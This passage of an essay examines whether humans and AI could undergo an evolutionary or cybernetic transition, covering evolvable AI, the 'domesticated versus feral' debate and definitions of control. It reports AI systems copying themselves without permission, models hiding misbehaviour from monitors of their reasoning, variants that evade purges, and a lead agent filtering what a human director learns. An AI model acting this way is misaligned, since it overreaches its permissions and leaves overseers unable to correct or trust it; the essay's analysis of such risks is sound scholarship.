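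Human groups share other features with bodies. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, list division of labour, communication and dependence on one another for survival and reproduction. They argue that life on the ground pushed early humans to cooperate more and more, until egalitarian societies suppressed much of the competition between their members. In their view, private property and inequality later revived that competition and prevented a full transition.

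Other researchers place the transition at very different times. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of articles, describes a proposal that a closed human group and its culture became a "sociont", a kind of early organism, at least half a million years ago. Another contributor thinks whole societies are gradually becoming crude organisms now, while Rainey considers a future transition.

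If experts disagree by half a million years about when a transition happened, the evidence for it is probably weak. Part of the difficulty is circular reasoning. In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) point out that biologists recognise a transition by features, such as inheritance at the level of the group, that the transition itself produces. They recommend looking first at how the group's members interact with each other and their surroundings. A transition involving AI could therefore be well under way before it met the biologists' criteria.

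### People and AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on the combination. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes merged. They start by noting that AI already shapes what people see, choose, believe and do. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports one mechanism that Rainey and Hochberg think is already operating, AI's influence on whom people choose as partners. Bownds (2025), in a post with the same title as their article, highlights the possibility that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI.

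For human–AI combinations to count as a new individual, Rainey's 2026 paper requires that they reproduce, differ from one another and pass the differences on. Dependence alone is not enough, because people and modern wheat depend on each other but reproduce separately. The paper describes three ways AI might become involved, only two of which could meet these requirements.

Today's language models most resemble the case that does not produce a new individual. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but neither the models nor any pairing of a person with a model produces offspring. Such a system can still affect which people have children. Rainey calls it a scaffold, something that changes the conditions of selection but does not itself evolve by that selection. He sees a borderline case if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular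 AI system.

A new individual could arise if AI systems formed lineages of their own and entered lasting partnerships with people, as the two microbes did. The partners' interests might diverge, so the partnership would need sanctions or policing.

The remaining possibility, which Rainey considers the clearest, is that children inherit AI from their parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines institutions that copy the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's devices. A reliable rule of transmission would be enough, so the AI would not have to enter anyone's genes. Rainey sees the beginnings of such a rule in the devices, data and subscriptions that parents already pass on.

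But these beginnings are very weak. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, and when a company replaces a model, nearly everyone's changes at once. Two families' assistants differ mainly in their settings and stored conversations, and little of either is likely to last the 25 years or so until a child becomes a parent. Natural selection would have few lasting differences to act on, and it would need many human generations.

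Companies could change much faster. They vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar company. Market competition would then favour the combinations of company and AI that reproduce most reliably, and companies would select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

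Franchises already do something like this with printed manuals, so we can study whether such copies evolve without waiting for advanced AI. Unlike cells in a body, however, employees would still have children independently of the company, and the company would replace them when they left. The new individual would consist mainly of the AI and its routines, and people would be a resource it uses.

In the complex cell, one of the two original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them. This follows from the theory only if a transition occurs, and the theory doesn't predict how likely that is. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute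 for Evolutionary Biology, the outcome depends on how societies govern the integration of AI.

Two recent papers also distinguish integration from a merger of minds. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) argues that a human–AI combination could have properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to think as one. In *Cognition spaces* (2026), by Solé, Seoane and colleagues including Hochberg, a person and an AI system that learn from each other are tightly coupled but remain distinct agents. Neither account requires anything like Russell's shared consciousness.

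### AI that evolves

AI might also evolve without merging with anyone. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote the 1995 book. Evolution requires only that things make copies, that the copies inherit differences, and that those differences affect how many more copies are made. It doesn't require genes or superhuman intelligence.

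Much depends on who controls the copying. Under "breeder" conditions, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy. Under "ecosystem" conditions, variants compete in an open environment, and those that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

Breeding is already routine in AI research. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes examples from the April paper. In one, a system evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

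The evidence about ecosystems comes mostly from artificial worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and strategies that nobody had programmed evolved from it. A parasite of 45 instructions soon appeared, which lacked the code for copying and used its neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs.

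Tierra shows what can happen once programs reproduce freely. It gives little evidence about whether AI systems will reach that point, because Ray supplied a working self-copier and a protected environment for it to run in. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper names two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

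Müller and colleagues expect that any imperfect attempt to control copying will favour the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is evasive, and each purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Suppose also that evasiveness is heritable and carries no disadvantage, and that the survivors multiply equally before the next purge. Evasive copies will then make up about 0.5% of the population after one purge, 20% after two and 93% after three.

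AI might also adapt faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and design its own variations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical models. In the first, natural selection acts on fixed behaviour. In the second, individuals also pass on what they learn. In the third, they generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, each model adapts faster than the one before. In the most favourable case, the gain from producing n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 to 100 variants doubles it.

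But the extra speed helps only if the system evaluates its variants correctly. When the test differs from what people want, more variants bring the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. So breeding can produce unwanted behaviour even if people keep complete control over which systems they copy.

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a new major transition. They point to growing complexity, new ways of passing on modifications and teams of AI agents that function as units. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that ordinary evolution shows similar trends on a smaller scale, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. Independent AI lineages would meet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's main 1995 criterion for a major transition, a new way of storing and transmitting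 information. But they would be a transition in individuality only if units that once reproduced separately had become parts of something larger. Biologists do not call a contagious cancer a transition, for example, although it is also a new lineage.

### Domesticated or feral

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry answered the April paper in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July 2026 letter to the same journal, and at greater length in an essay. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection makes AI selfish only if it reproduces without human supervision. Boudry calls an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he expects, like Heylighen, that companies, customers and regulators will select for helpful and obedient AI.

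His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its agents produce offspring only if they do well on programming tests that people chose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that people decide which of the successors an AI system proposes will run.

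Müller and colleagues object that many models are available for anyone to copy and modify, and that users may select for engagement or for evading filters even if developers select for obedience. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, and that medieval farmers and dog owners didn't coordinate their choices either. In Boudry's view, if some people breed harmful AI, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette.

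However, breeders can produce something that none of them intends. Rice farmers pulled up the barnyard grass they could tell apart from young rice. They controlled which weeds survived, and over many generations they bred barnyard grass that looked more like rice.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on success. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively. But a model that conceals its deception is more likely to escape retraining, like the grass. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour but continued it.

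The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with farm animals, which people bred for traits that do not help the animals escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer has no information about its operators, whereas a system that can write software and recognise when someone is testing it has abilities directly relevant to controlling it, whether or not it has any motive to use them.

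Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeders had an easier task, though, because a dog does not know which of its actions will decide whether it breeds, and one bad dog can do only limited damage.

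The reply argues that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. Lo and Zhao also mention an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such events undermine Boudry's claim that all current AI is fully domesticated, but they are not evolution, which would require the copies to persist, vary and compete over many generations.

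Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking this by assessing five things: whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its memories, tools or code persist in them, whether it has ways to vary these, whether pressures favour some variants over others, and whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers. An auditor could find all five before any harm occurred, which makes the proposal more useful for forecasting than the question of whether AI counts as a major transition.

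Both sides want to keep self-copying AI from spreading freely, but Boudry thinks it will probably do so at some point anyway. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone wild again, shows that domestication is often reversible. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is a reasonable expectation for a parasite that depends on one host species, but a parasite with several can survive the loss of one. Biologists blame a fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species for the probable extinction of about 90 of them.

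### Building on the old or replacing it

In his 1995 *Dialogue*, Turchin rejected the idea that machines will displace the people who made them, arguing that evolution builds each new level on what already exists. Szathmáry disagrees and warns that evolvable AI could replace people or at least dominate them.

The history of life supports Turchin in some cases but not in others.

| New form | Older form | What happened to the older form | Did the new form still need it? |
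|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Single cells | Some became parts of bodies, others still live alone | Yes, bodies consist of cells |
| DNA as hereditary material | RNA as hereditary material | RNA still carries genetic messages and helps to make proteins | Yes |
| Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen | Microbes that oxygen poisons | They lost most of the Earth's surface but survive in places such as mud and guts | No |
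| Human hunters | Mammoths and other large animals | Many species died out | No, people had other food |
| Motor vehicles | Working horses | In the United States, horses and mules fell from about 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 | Only until engines could do the work |

Müller and colleagues use cyanobacteria to show that a successful form can devastate others without hostility. Boudry argues that winners seldom wipe out their rivals, but he mentions the large animals that humans hunted to extinction as an exception. He attributes this exception to the hunters' intelligence and technology, and adds that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. His explanation of the exception is not very reassuring about superintelligence, which would presumably have the same advantages over humans.

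Cyanobacteria displaced other microbes, but some of them also moved into larger cells and became the chloroplasts that plants use to capture sunlight. Evolution does build on what exists, as Turchin said, but new forms preserve older ones only where they still need them. A body cannot survive without its cells, but it can easily destroy a competitor or outlast something that only helped it get started.

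In 1982, the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, and that the organic molecules they helped to produce later replaced them as the carriers of heredity. The roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the idea in 1988 to predict that machines would take over from people. There is no good evidence that life began with clay, so the idea is an extreme illustration of how a new system could displace the one it was built on, but it doesn't show that this has ever happened.

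AI depends on people, but people are not its components the way cells are components of a body. Models are trained on human writing, which would still exist without the people who wrote it. Models also need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Machines could in principle learn to do these jobs, and Turchin's argument would weaken as AI came to depend less on people.

Lo and Zhao's coexistence model shows how the dependence might work. Copies of an AI system share software and hardware, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people then prefer to restore the copies that have helped them, helpfulness improves a copy's chance of being restored, though it slows growth in normal times.

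Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of AI generations, and helping people reduces a copy's growth by 10%. If people always restore the right copies and AI cannot repair itself, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is the first number divided by the second:

0.02 / 0.10 = 20%

If people judge correctly only 90% of the time, the share falls to about 8%, and below roughly 86% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, the share drops to zero once AI's own capacity for repair exceeds about a fifth of what people provide. In the model, then, selection can stop favouring helpfulness while AI still relies on people for most of its repairs. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in real AI systems.

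In the model, helpful AI increases the human population and selfish AI reduces it, so people can die out even when selection favours some help. Checking which copies deserve restoration also takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the checks, those who leave the work to others do better, and the checking eventually stops.

In the model, AI that cannot repair itself at all does not drive people to extinction. As the human population shrinks, AI recovers less well from its failures, so it becomes rarer and does less damage.

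## What would count as a new level of control

Biologists can test for a new level by checking whether the parts of a whole still reproduce on their own. Turchin looks for a new controller instead, but his definition is so broad that the test excludes very little. Even a molecule counts as a metasystem, and a controller may control just one system and have no representation of it.

Heylighen and Joslyn, Turchin's closest colleagues, offered more precise definitions in a 1995 collection of papers, the Principia Cybernetica Project's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"*. They noted that Heylighen's definition differed in some respects from Turchin's and that there was no consensus yet on many of the topics. The differences matter for AI because the same system can be a new level of control under one definition and an ordinary tool under another.

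### The hydrogen molecule

A hydrogen molecule consists of two protons and the electrons around them. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Harmonic Oscillator as a Control System*, Turchin treats the protons as the controlled system and the electrons as the controller. The distance between the protons is x, and they rest at a distance x0 of about 74 trillionths of a metre. Suppose something bumps one proton and gives the pair a momentum p. Three standard equations of mechanics describe what follows:

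dx/dt = p/m (perception)

F = −k(x − x0) (information)

dp/dt = F (action)

In the first equation, the momentum changes the distance at a rate that depends on the mass m. Turchin calls this perception because the distance represents the state of the protons. In the second, the error in the distance produces a force F in the opposite direction, where k is the stiffness of the bond. In the third, the force changes the momentum, so the protons slow down and turn back. The distance swings around x0 about 130 trillion times a second, and the molecule stays intact unless the bump was too hard.

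This resembles a thermostat in that an error leads to something that reduces it, but a weight on a spring obeys the same equations. Turchin acknowledged that no part of the electron shell stores the distance or the goal, and that the molecule only behaves as if it had a goal. It is also unclear why the electrons should be the controller, since the protons also hold the electrons in place. Turchin and Heylighen (1996), in *Special Cases of Control*, accept this and class the oscillator with systems in which the two sides act on each other in much the same way, such as two parties in a conflict.

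Their list of special cases also includes control without perception and control without action. *Blind control* (Turchin, 1996) gives the example of a programmed oven, which lacks perception because it heats on schedule whatever happens to the food. A theory about a language lacks action, since it represents the language without changing it. Such limiting cases are common in mathematics, where a circle is a special kind of ellipse. But if perception, action, a stored goal and the difference between the two sides can each be missing, it is hard to say what would show that something is not a controller.

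Turchin's defence was that controllers differ in strength, although he then left strength out of his diagrams. He measured the strength of a hydrogen molecule's controller by the molecule's binding energy, the roughly 4.5 electronvolts needed to break it apart. The forces in an atomic nucleus are far stronger. Two unconnected hydrogen atoms also fit the scheme, as a "molecule" with a binding energy of zero and a practically nonexistent controller.

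Energy is a poor measure of control outside physics. A thermostat uses much less energy than the heater it switches on, and a general's order uses less than one soldier's walk to the front. A better measure would be how many options the controlled systems lose, but Turchin set no minimum for that either.

### Can anyone count the levels?

The number of levels also depends on the scope the analyst chooses. Principia Cybernetica allows the scope to be just part of the system under study. If a country drafts a million people, the scope can be a single conscript, with a scale of one million, a regiment of 2,000, with a scale of 500, or the whole country, with a scale of one. Since a scale of one is enough, buying an alarm clock counts as a metasystem transition. Scale does not indicate importance either, because 12 grams of diamond contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, while humanity has only about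 eight billion members.

Turchin and Heylighen themselves counted the levels differently. Turchin's sequence from the moving cell to culture has six steps, while Heylighen's 1995 list of the most important transitions has eleven. Heylighen started earlier, with mechanical motion, which explains most of the difference. But from the simple reflex onwards, where the lists cover the same ground, Turchin has five steps and Heylighen six. Heylighen's extra step, metarationality, comes between thinking and social interaction.

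Heylighen (1996), in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, admits that observers choose which distinctions to make, but argues that the choice is not arbitrary. A level is a good place to stop describing a system if the details below it don't affect what happens above. Someone describing a building can stop at the bricks, because it makes no difference to the building whether they are clay, concrete or plastic, but someone describing a human body can't stop at the cells, because what a cell does depends on its molecules.

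This suggests a test for some of the levels in a society. If a company keeps working in the same way after new people have replaced all its employees, the company is a real level of organisation. But the test doesn't show whether the company controls its employees or just outlasts them.

Levels of control may also form several hierarchies rather than one. Joslyn points out in *Levels of Control and Closure in Complex Semiotic Systems* (2000) that a part can belong to several wholes at once. A woman may be an employee under a team leader and a director, a citizen under a government, and a user of a platform whose software selects what she sees. An AI that gains control in one of these hierarchies does not necessarily gain any in the others.

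### Heylighen's definition

In 1995, Heylighen defined a metasystem as a constrained variation of constrained variety. A system, in his terms, constrains variety by ruling out some possible states. For example, only a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences can produce a living organism. Variation is change from one state to another, and a metasystem exists when something also restricts which changes can happen.

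Heylighen (1994), in *Sexuality as a Metasystem Transition*, gives the example of sexual reproduction. Mutations change DNA at random and usually do harm, while recombination mixes two sequences that have each already produced a viable organism. A stretch of ten DNA letters, with four possible letters at each position, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Mutation could eventually produce any of them, but if the two parental sequences differ at three positions, recombination can produce only 2^3 = 8.

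The definition excludes wholes that are merely larger than their parts. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Supersystem*, the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff calls such a whole a supersystem and warns against confusing it with a metasystem, which represents another system or operates on a higher logical level. A diamond would be only a supersystem, because its bonds fix where the atoms sit but no mechanism selects which other arrangements they may move into.

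Heylighen's definition is still very broad, since his own list of transitions begins with mechanical motion, long before life. It also allows a metasystem to exist without a controller, whereas Turchin had joined the two. In the example of sex, the metasystem is the species, which has no separate part that steers its members, yet Heylighen described control as a constraint that a separate system imposes. The global brain could therefore be a metasystem in his sense, as a species is, without controlling the people in it.

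### Joslyn's definition

*Semantic Control Systems* (Joslyn, 1995) distinguishes control from stable equilibrium, arguing that control systems would be "omnipresent" if every stable equilibrium counted as control. In control, a variable stays steady despite changes in its surroundings that would otherwise move it. A ball in a valley would be under control only if it stayed at one point on the slope while the valley changed shape or gravity grew stronger.

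Boiling water fails this condition. It bubbles at a constant rate over a constant flame, but when someone turns up the flame, it boils faster and nothing resists the change. Joslyn also excludes keeping a variable steady by isolating it from its surroundings or by fixing it in place, like a ball stuck to a pedestal. Neither method requires the system to counter disturbances.

Joslyn's other condition is that the system follows a rule that could have been different. He imagines a simple organism that lives in the sea between warm water above and cold water below. It can sense that it is too hot, too cold or just right, and it can swim up, swim down or do nothing. A rule assigns one of the three actions to each of the three sensations, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. To keep its temperature steady, the organism must swim down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold. It can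 do anything when the temperature is just right, so three of the rules work. Natural selection has to pick one of these three out of the 27, which takes log2(27/3) = 3.17 bits of information.

The hydrogen molecule meets neither condition. If another hydrogen atom comes very close, the bond lengthens, and nothing in the molecule acts to restore the old distance. There were no other force laws for selection or an engineer to choose from. Cosmic rays fail too, because they don't keep anything steady.

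Joslyn only suggested that a metasystem transition should require control in this strict sense, and he noted that this would exclude some self-organising chemical systems. It would still include organisms, thermostats and armies. This is the most useful of the definitions for AI because it specifies something observable, a variable that stays steady when it would be expected to change.

### Control with no one in charge

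Turchin's formula for a metasystem includes a controller, but Heylighen insists nobody is in charge of the global brain, so it seems he can't also call it a new level of control.

Heylighen (2007) reasonably replies in *The Global Superorganism* that a function need not have its own organ. The heart does most of the body's pumping, but the immune system is spread throughout the body. He proposes that the market is a similarly distributed control system.

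A simple market for bread shows what such a system does and does not control. Suppose that at a price P, buyers want 100 − 10P thousand loaves a day and bakers offer 20 + 10P thousand. The two amounts are equal at a price of 4, when people buy 60,000 loaves a day. Then a bad harvest reduces what bakers offer by 20,000 loaves a day at every price. At the old price, buyers would still want 60,000 loaves but find only 40,000. The price rises to 5, where both amounts are 50,000.

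The market has closed the gap that the harvest would otherwise have left between how much bread people want to buy and how much bakers offer. It did so through a representation, the price, and by a rule that could have been different, since a government could have rationed bread instead. This meets Joslyn's conditions for control. But the market did not hold steady the amount of bread people eat, which fell by a sixth. We have to look at what stays the same after a disturbance to find out what a distributed controller controls, and that may not be what people would have chosen.

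A single buyer in the bread market has to accept the price and has almost no effect on it, so the market controls the buyer far more than the reverse. All the buyers together, however, have a great deal of influence on the price. A similar distinction applies to *Volvox*, a spherical colony of algae up to a millimetre across. According to Sharov, the cells decide where the colony swims by a kind of "voting", in which it goes the way most of them are heading and no single cell can change its course.

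Distributed control therefore exists, and the lack of a ruler doesn't refute Heylighen. But he still has to identify a variable that the global brain keeps steady. If a disturbance should move some quantity by ten units and it moves by only one, something has countered 90% of the disturbance, and we can look for the mechanism. Steadiness alone proves little, though. *Freedom and Constraint in a Metasystem Transition* (Joslyn, 1992) describes an isolated container of gas in which the pressure and temperature become constant while the molecules move in the greatest possible disorder.

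The internet counts as a new level of control over the delivery of data. When a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, routers send the traffic another way and most messages still arrive. But this control doesn't extend to what people write.

Carbon dioxide is a harder case. The human body keeps carbon dioxide in the blood within a narrow range by changing how fast it breathes. People also measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and in 1992 governments adopted the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases. The concentration has still risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 420. Humanity represents the variable and has a goal for it, but has acted too weakly to meet that goal. For this variable, at least, humanity and its computers are not yet a controller, though their network may contain thousands of working control systems.

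### Five questions

Combining these definitions gives a test with five questions: what is controlled, what controls it, what representation the controller uses, what goal it works towards, and whether the controlled side can override it. Turchin's definition does not include the last question, but without it we can't distinguish a tool from a system that rules its users.

| System | What controls what | Representation | Goal | Can the controlled side override it? |
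|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Commanders control soldiers | Reports and maps | Set by the government | One soldier can't, but a mass mutiny can |
| Recommendation system | A program controls what users see, and partly what they do | Records of clicks and viewing time | Set by the company, for example more viewing | Yes, any user can leave |
| Team of AI agents under a human director | The director controls the agents, often through a lead agent | The agents' reports and test results | Set by the director | It should not be able to, but it can influence what the director learns |
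| Superintelligence that outperforms people without steering them | It controls nothing outside itself | It may have an excellent one | Perhaps to solve the problems people give it | There is nothing to override |
| Superintelligence that allocates a society's resources | The AI controls production and supply | Data on stocks, needs and orders | Set by lawmakers, or by the AI | This decides whether the AI is at the top |

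The army is the easiest case, but even there the people being controlled have some power. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Military control depends on each soldier expecting the others to obey.

A recommendation system fully controls the list on the screen but only partly controls the user's behaviour, and it is hard to say how much. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed some users posts in chronological order instead. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised their political views were. This suggests that the ranking strongly affected how people spent their time but had little effect on their opinions, at least in that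 period. A claim that "the algorithm controls us" should therefore specify which behaviour is controlled.

In the team of AI agents, the weak point is the director's representation of the team. Suppose fifty agents each write 2,000 words of reports an hour, or 100,000 words in total. A director who reads 250 words a minute can read 15,000 of these in an hour, or 15%. The director will probably ask a lead agent for a summary and decide from that. If the lead agent chooses what to include based on what the director is likely to approve, it has a representation of the director and is limiting the director's choices. Each then controls the other, which Principia Cybernetica describes as a combination of two control relations. The director still has the authority to stop the team but may not learn of a reason to.

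### Why greater ability is not enough

A superintelligence that only took in mathematical problems and printed proofs would not control its users, even though it would be far more capable than any of them. Joslyn makes this distinction between a controller and a model. A controller forms a closed loop in which it measures its surroundings, interprets the result, decides what to do and acts on those surroundings, whereas a model only measures and represents them.

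Control doesn't require much ability either. A simple sensor under the road can stop even very capable drivers by changing a traffic light, because the law and other drivers support the signal. The sensor is a controller because of its place in the control loop.

A model can take such a place without becoming more capable. A road map does not control drivers, however accurate it is. A navigation app that detects a traffic jam and sends drivers down side streets controls them to some extent, because its next measurement depends on where it sent them. The mathematical superintelligence would also take such a place if a government began asking it for economic advice, following the advice and reporting the results back.

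More ability can even reduce the number of levels. In *Control hierarchy*, Heylighen and Joslyn say that organisations have become flatter because education and technology have made individuals better at regulating their own work. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and each manager can supervise ten people. It needs 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one director, which is three levels of management. If AI tools let each manager supervise 32 people, the company needs only 32 supervisors and one director, which is two levels.

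Ability still matters, because it affects who could gain control. By Ashby's principle of requisite variety, a system with more possible responses can counter more of what people do to stop it. A superintelligence that leaves people alone does not control them, but if they do not control it either, they depend on it continuing to leave them alone.

### Who is at the top?

Turchin and Joslyn assumed that a computer's user is at the top. Joslyn later supported a similar view by arguing that engineers choose the rule an artificial control system follows, so its goals are really those of its designers.

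This works for a thermostat, whose designer chose the rule directly. It is less convincing for an AI system that got its rules from training, because developers choose the data and the criteria for success and then leave a program to search for the rules. Joslyn's sea organism illustrates the problem. Suppose engineers build a robot version and train it in a tank that is sometimes too hot but never too cold. Training will keep any rule that sends the robot down when it is too hot, and nine of the 27 rules do. Only three of these nine also send it up when it is too cold. The other six work in the tank but would fail in the sea when the robot gets too cold. The robot may therefore not have acquired the engineers' goal of keeping the temperature steady.

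Even if training gives a system the intended goal, its users are at the top only if they can change that goal or stop the system. Suppose parliament can revise the goal of the AI that allocates a society's resources every year, and can switch the AI off. The AI is then a new level of control over producers and suppliers, with parliament above it. But if officials would need six months to organise supplies without the AI and the shops hold two weeks of food, parliament could not switch it off without risking a famine. The AI would then be at the top for most purposes, though not by law. Parliament would also have to notice that something was wrong, and might have to rely on statistics compiled by the AI to do so.

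AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

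Under this test, the distinction depends on who sets the goal. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and the car controls the steering and the brakes. But how much a goal determines depends on the task. Suppose an AI that runs a health service has 1,024 possible plans, and the government tells it to shorten waiting times. If half of the plans would do that, the instruction rules out 512. Picking one plan from 1,024 is equivalent to making ten yes-or-no choices, so the government has made one and the AI makes the other nine. A destination determines most of what a passenger cares about, but the nine choices left to the AI could include which patients wait, which hospitals close and who pays.

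## Can past transitions support a forecast?

We can use the five questions to identify a new level of control that already exists. To forecast one, we would also need a rule that earlier transitions followed and a reason to think the rule still holds when the new controller is an AI system or a worldwide network.

### Turchin's own standard

Turchin held that a statement has meaning only if it helps to generate predictions. In the *Dialogue*, which Principia Cybernetica published online, he defines a prediction as a claim that some process will reach a stage specified in advance. For example, someone who says that Portland is 107 miles from Boston predicts that a driver who sets the odometer to zero in Boston will read 107 on arrival. In Turchin's view, a statement's meaning is vague if we see only vaguely how it leads to predictions, and the statement is meaningless to us if we can't see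 how it leads to any.

By this standard, "humanity will undergo another metasystem transition" is vague at best, because it doesn't imply what to measure or when to conclude that the prediction has failed. Principia Cybernetica nevertheless presents the theory as making predictions about the possible future of humanity and life.

Turchin thought that the law of evolution describes only what is possible. According to the foreword to his 1977 book, he did not see evolution as purposeful or preordained, because it works by trial and error. A theory of what is possible can still make predictions if it rules something out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. But humanity could integrate, stagnate or die out without contradicting Turchin's theory.

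### Shorter and shorter gaps

The best evidence for a rule comes from biology. In *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions*, De Castro and McShea (2022) date the first organism at each of four levels of nesting, in which smaller organisms make up larger ones.

| Level | First appearance | Time since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | 3.8 billion years ago | |
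| Complex cells, with mitochondria | 1.8 billion years ago | 2 billion years |
| Multicellular organisms | 1 billion years ago | 800 million years |
| Highly integrated colonies | 480 million years ago | 520 million years |

The colonies in the last row are bryozoans, small sea animals that live joined together. In many species, different members specialise in feeding, reproduction and defence.

The shrinking gaps are surprising, because larger organisms reproduce more slowly and in smaller numbers, which should slow the search for new forms. De Castro and McShea suggest that each new level makes the next one easier to find, because there are more ready-made parts to combine. Four types of cell in groups of three allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. A colony can use whole animals as parts, as well as cells and bacteria, much as an engineer can build a device from finished circuit boards as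 well as metal and plastic. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calculated whether this effect is large enough to explain the curve.

Heylighen makes a similar argument about society. He uses a model by the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which N is the world's population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, the population grows towards the number that technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there is more of it and when there are more people to invent things. If the population stays close to its limit, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

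The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. Heylighen lists several attempts to date a singularity by extrapolating population, machine intelligence or economic growth, with estimates ranging from 2005 to 2062. He says he has little confidence in these dates but believes the acceleration itself points to a metasystem transition.

### A trend is not a law

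The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law holds wherever its conditions hold, but a trend is only a record of what has happened in one place over one period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper's example was population growth, which he said could persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

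This happened to Korotayev's model after 1962, when population growth slowed because people began to have smaller families. Neither equation has a term for that. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but the population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

Heylighen replies that the growth may have moved from the number of people to their "human potential", which he admits is hard to quantify. Replacing a variable that failed with one that is hard to measure makes it harder to detect if the forecast fails again. He does suggest productivity as a measure. The model requires productivity's percentage growth rate to keep rising, but output per hour in the United States grew by almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to the early 1970s and has grown more slowly on average since then.

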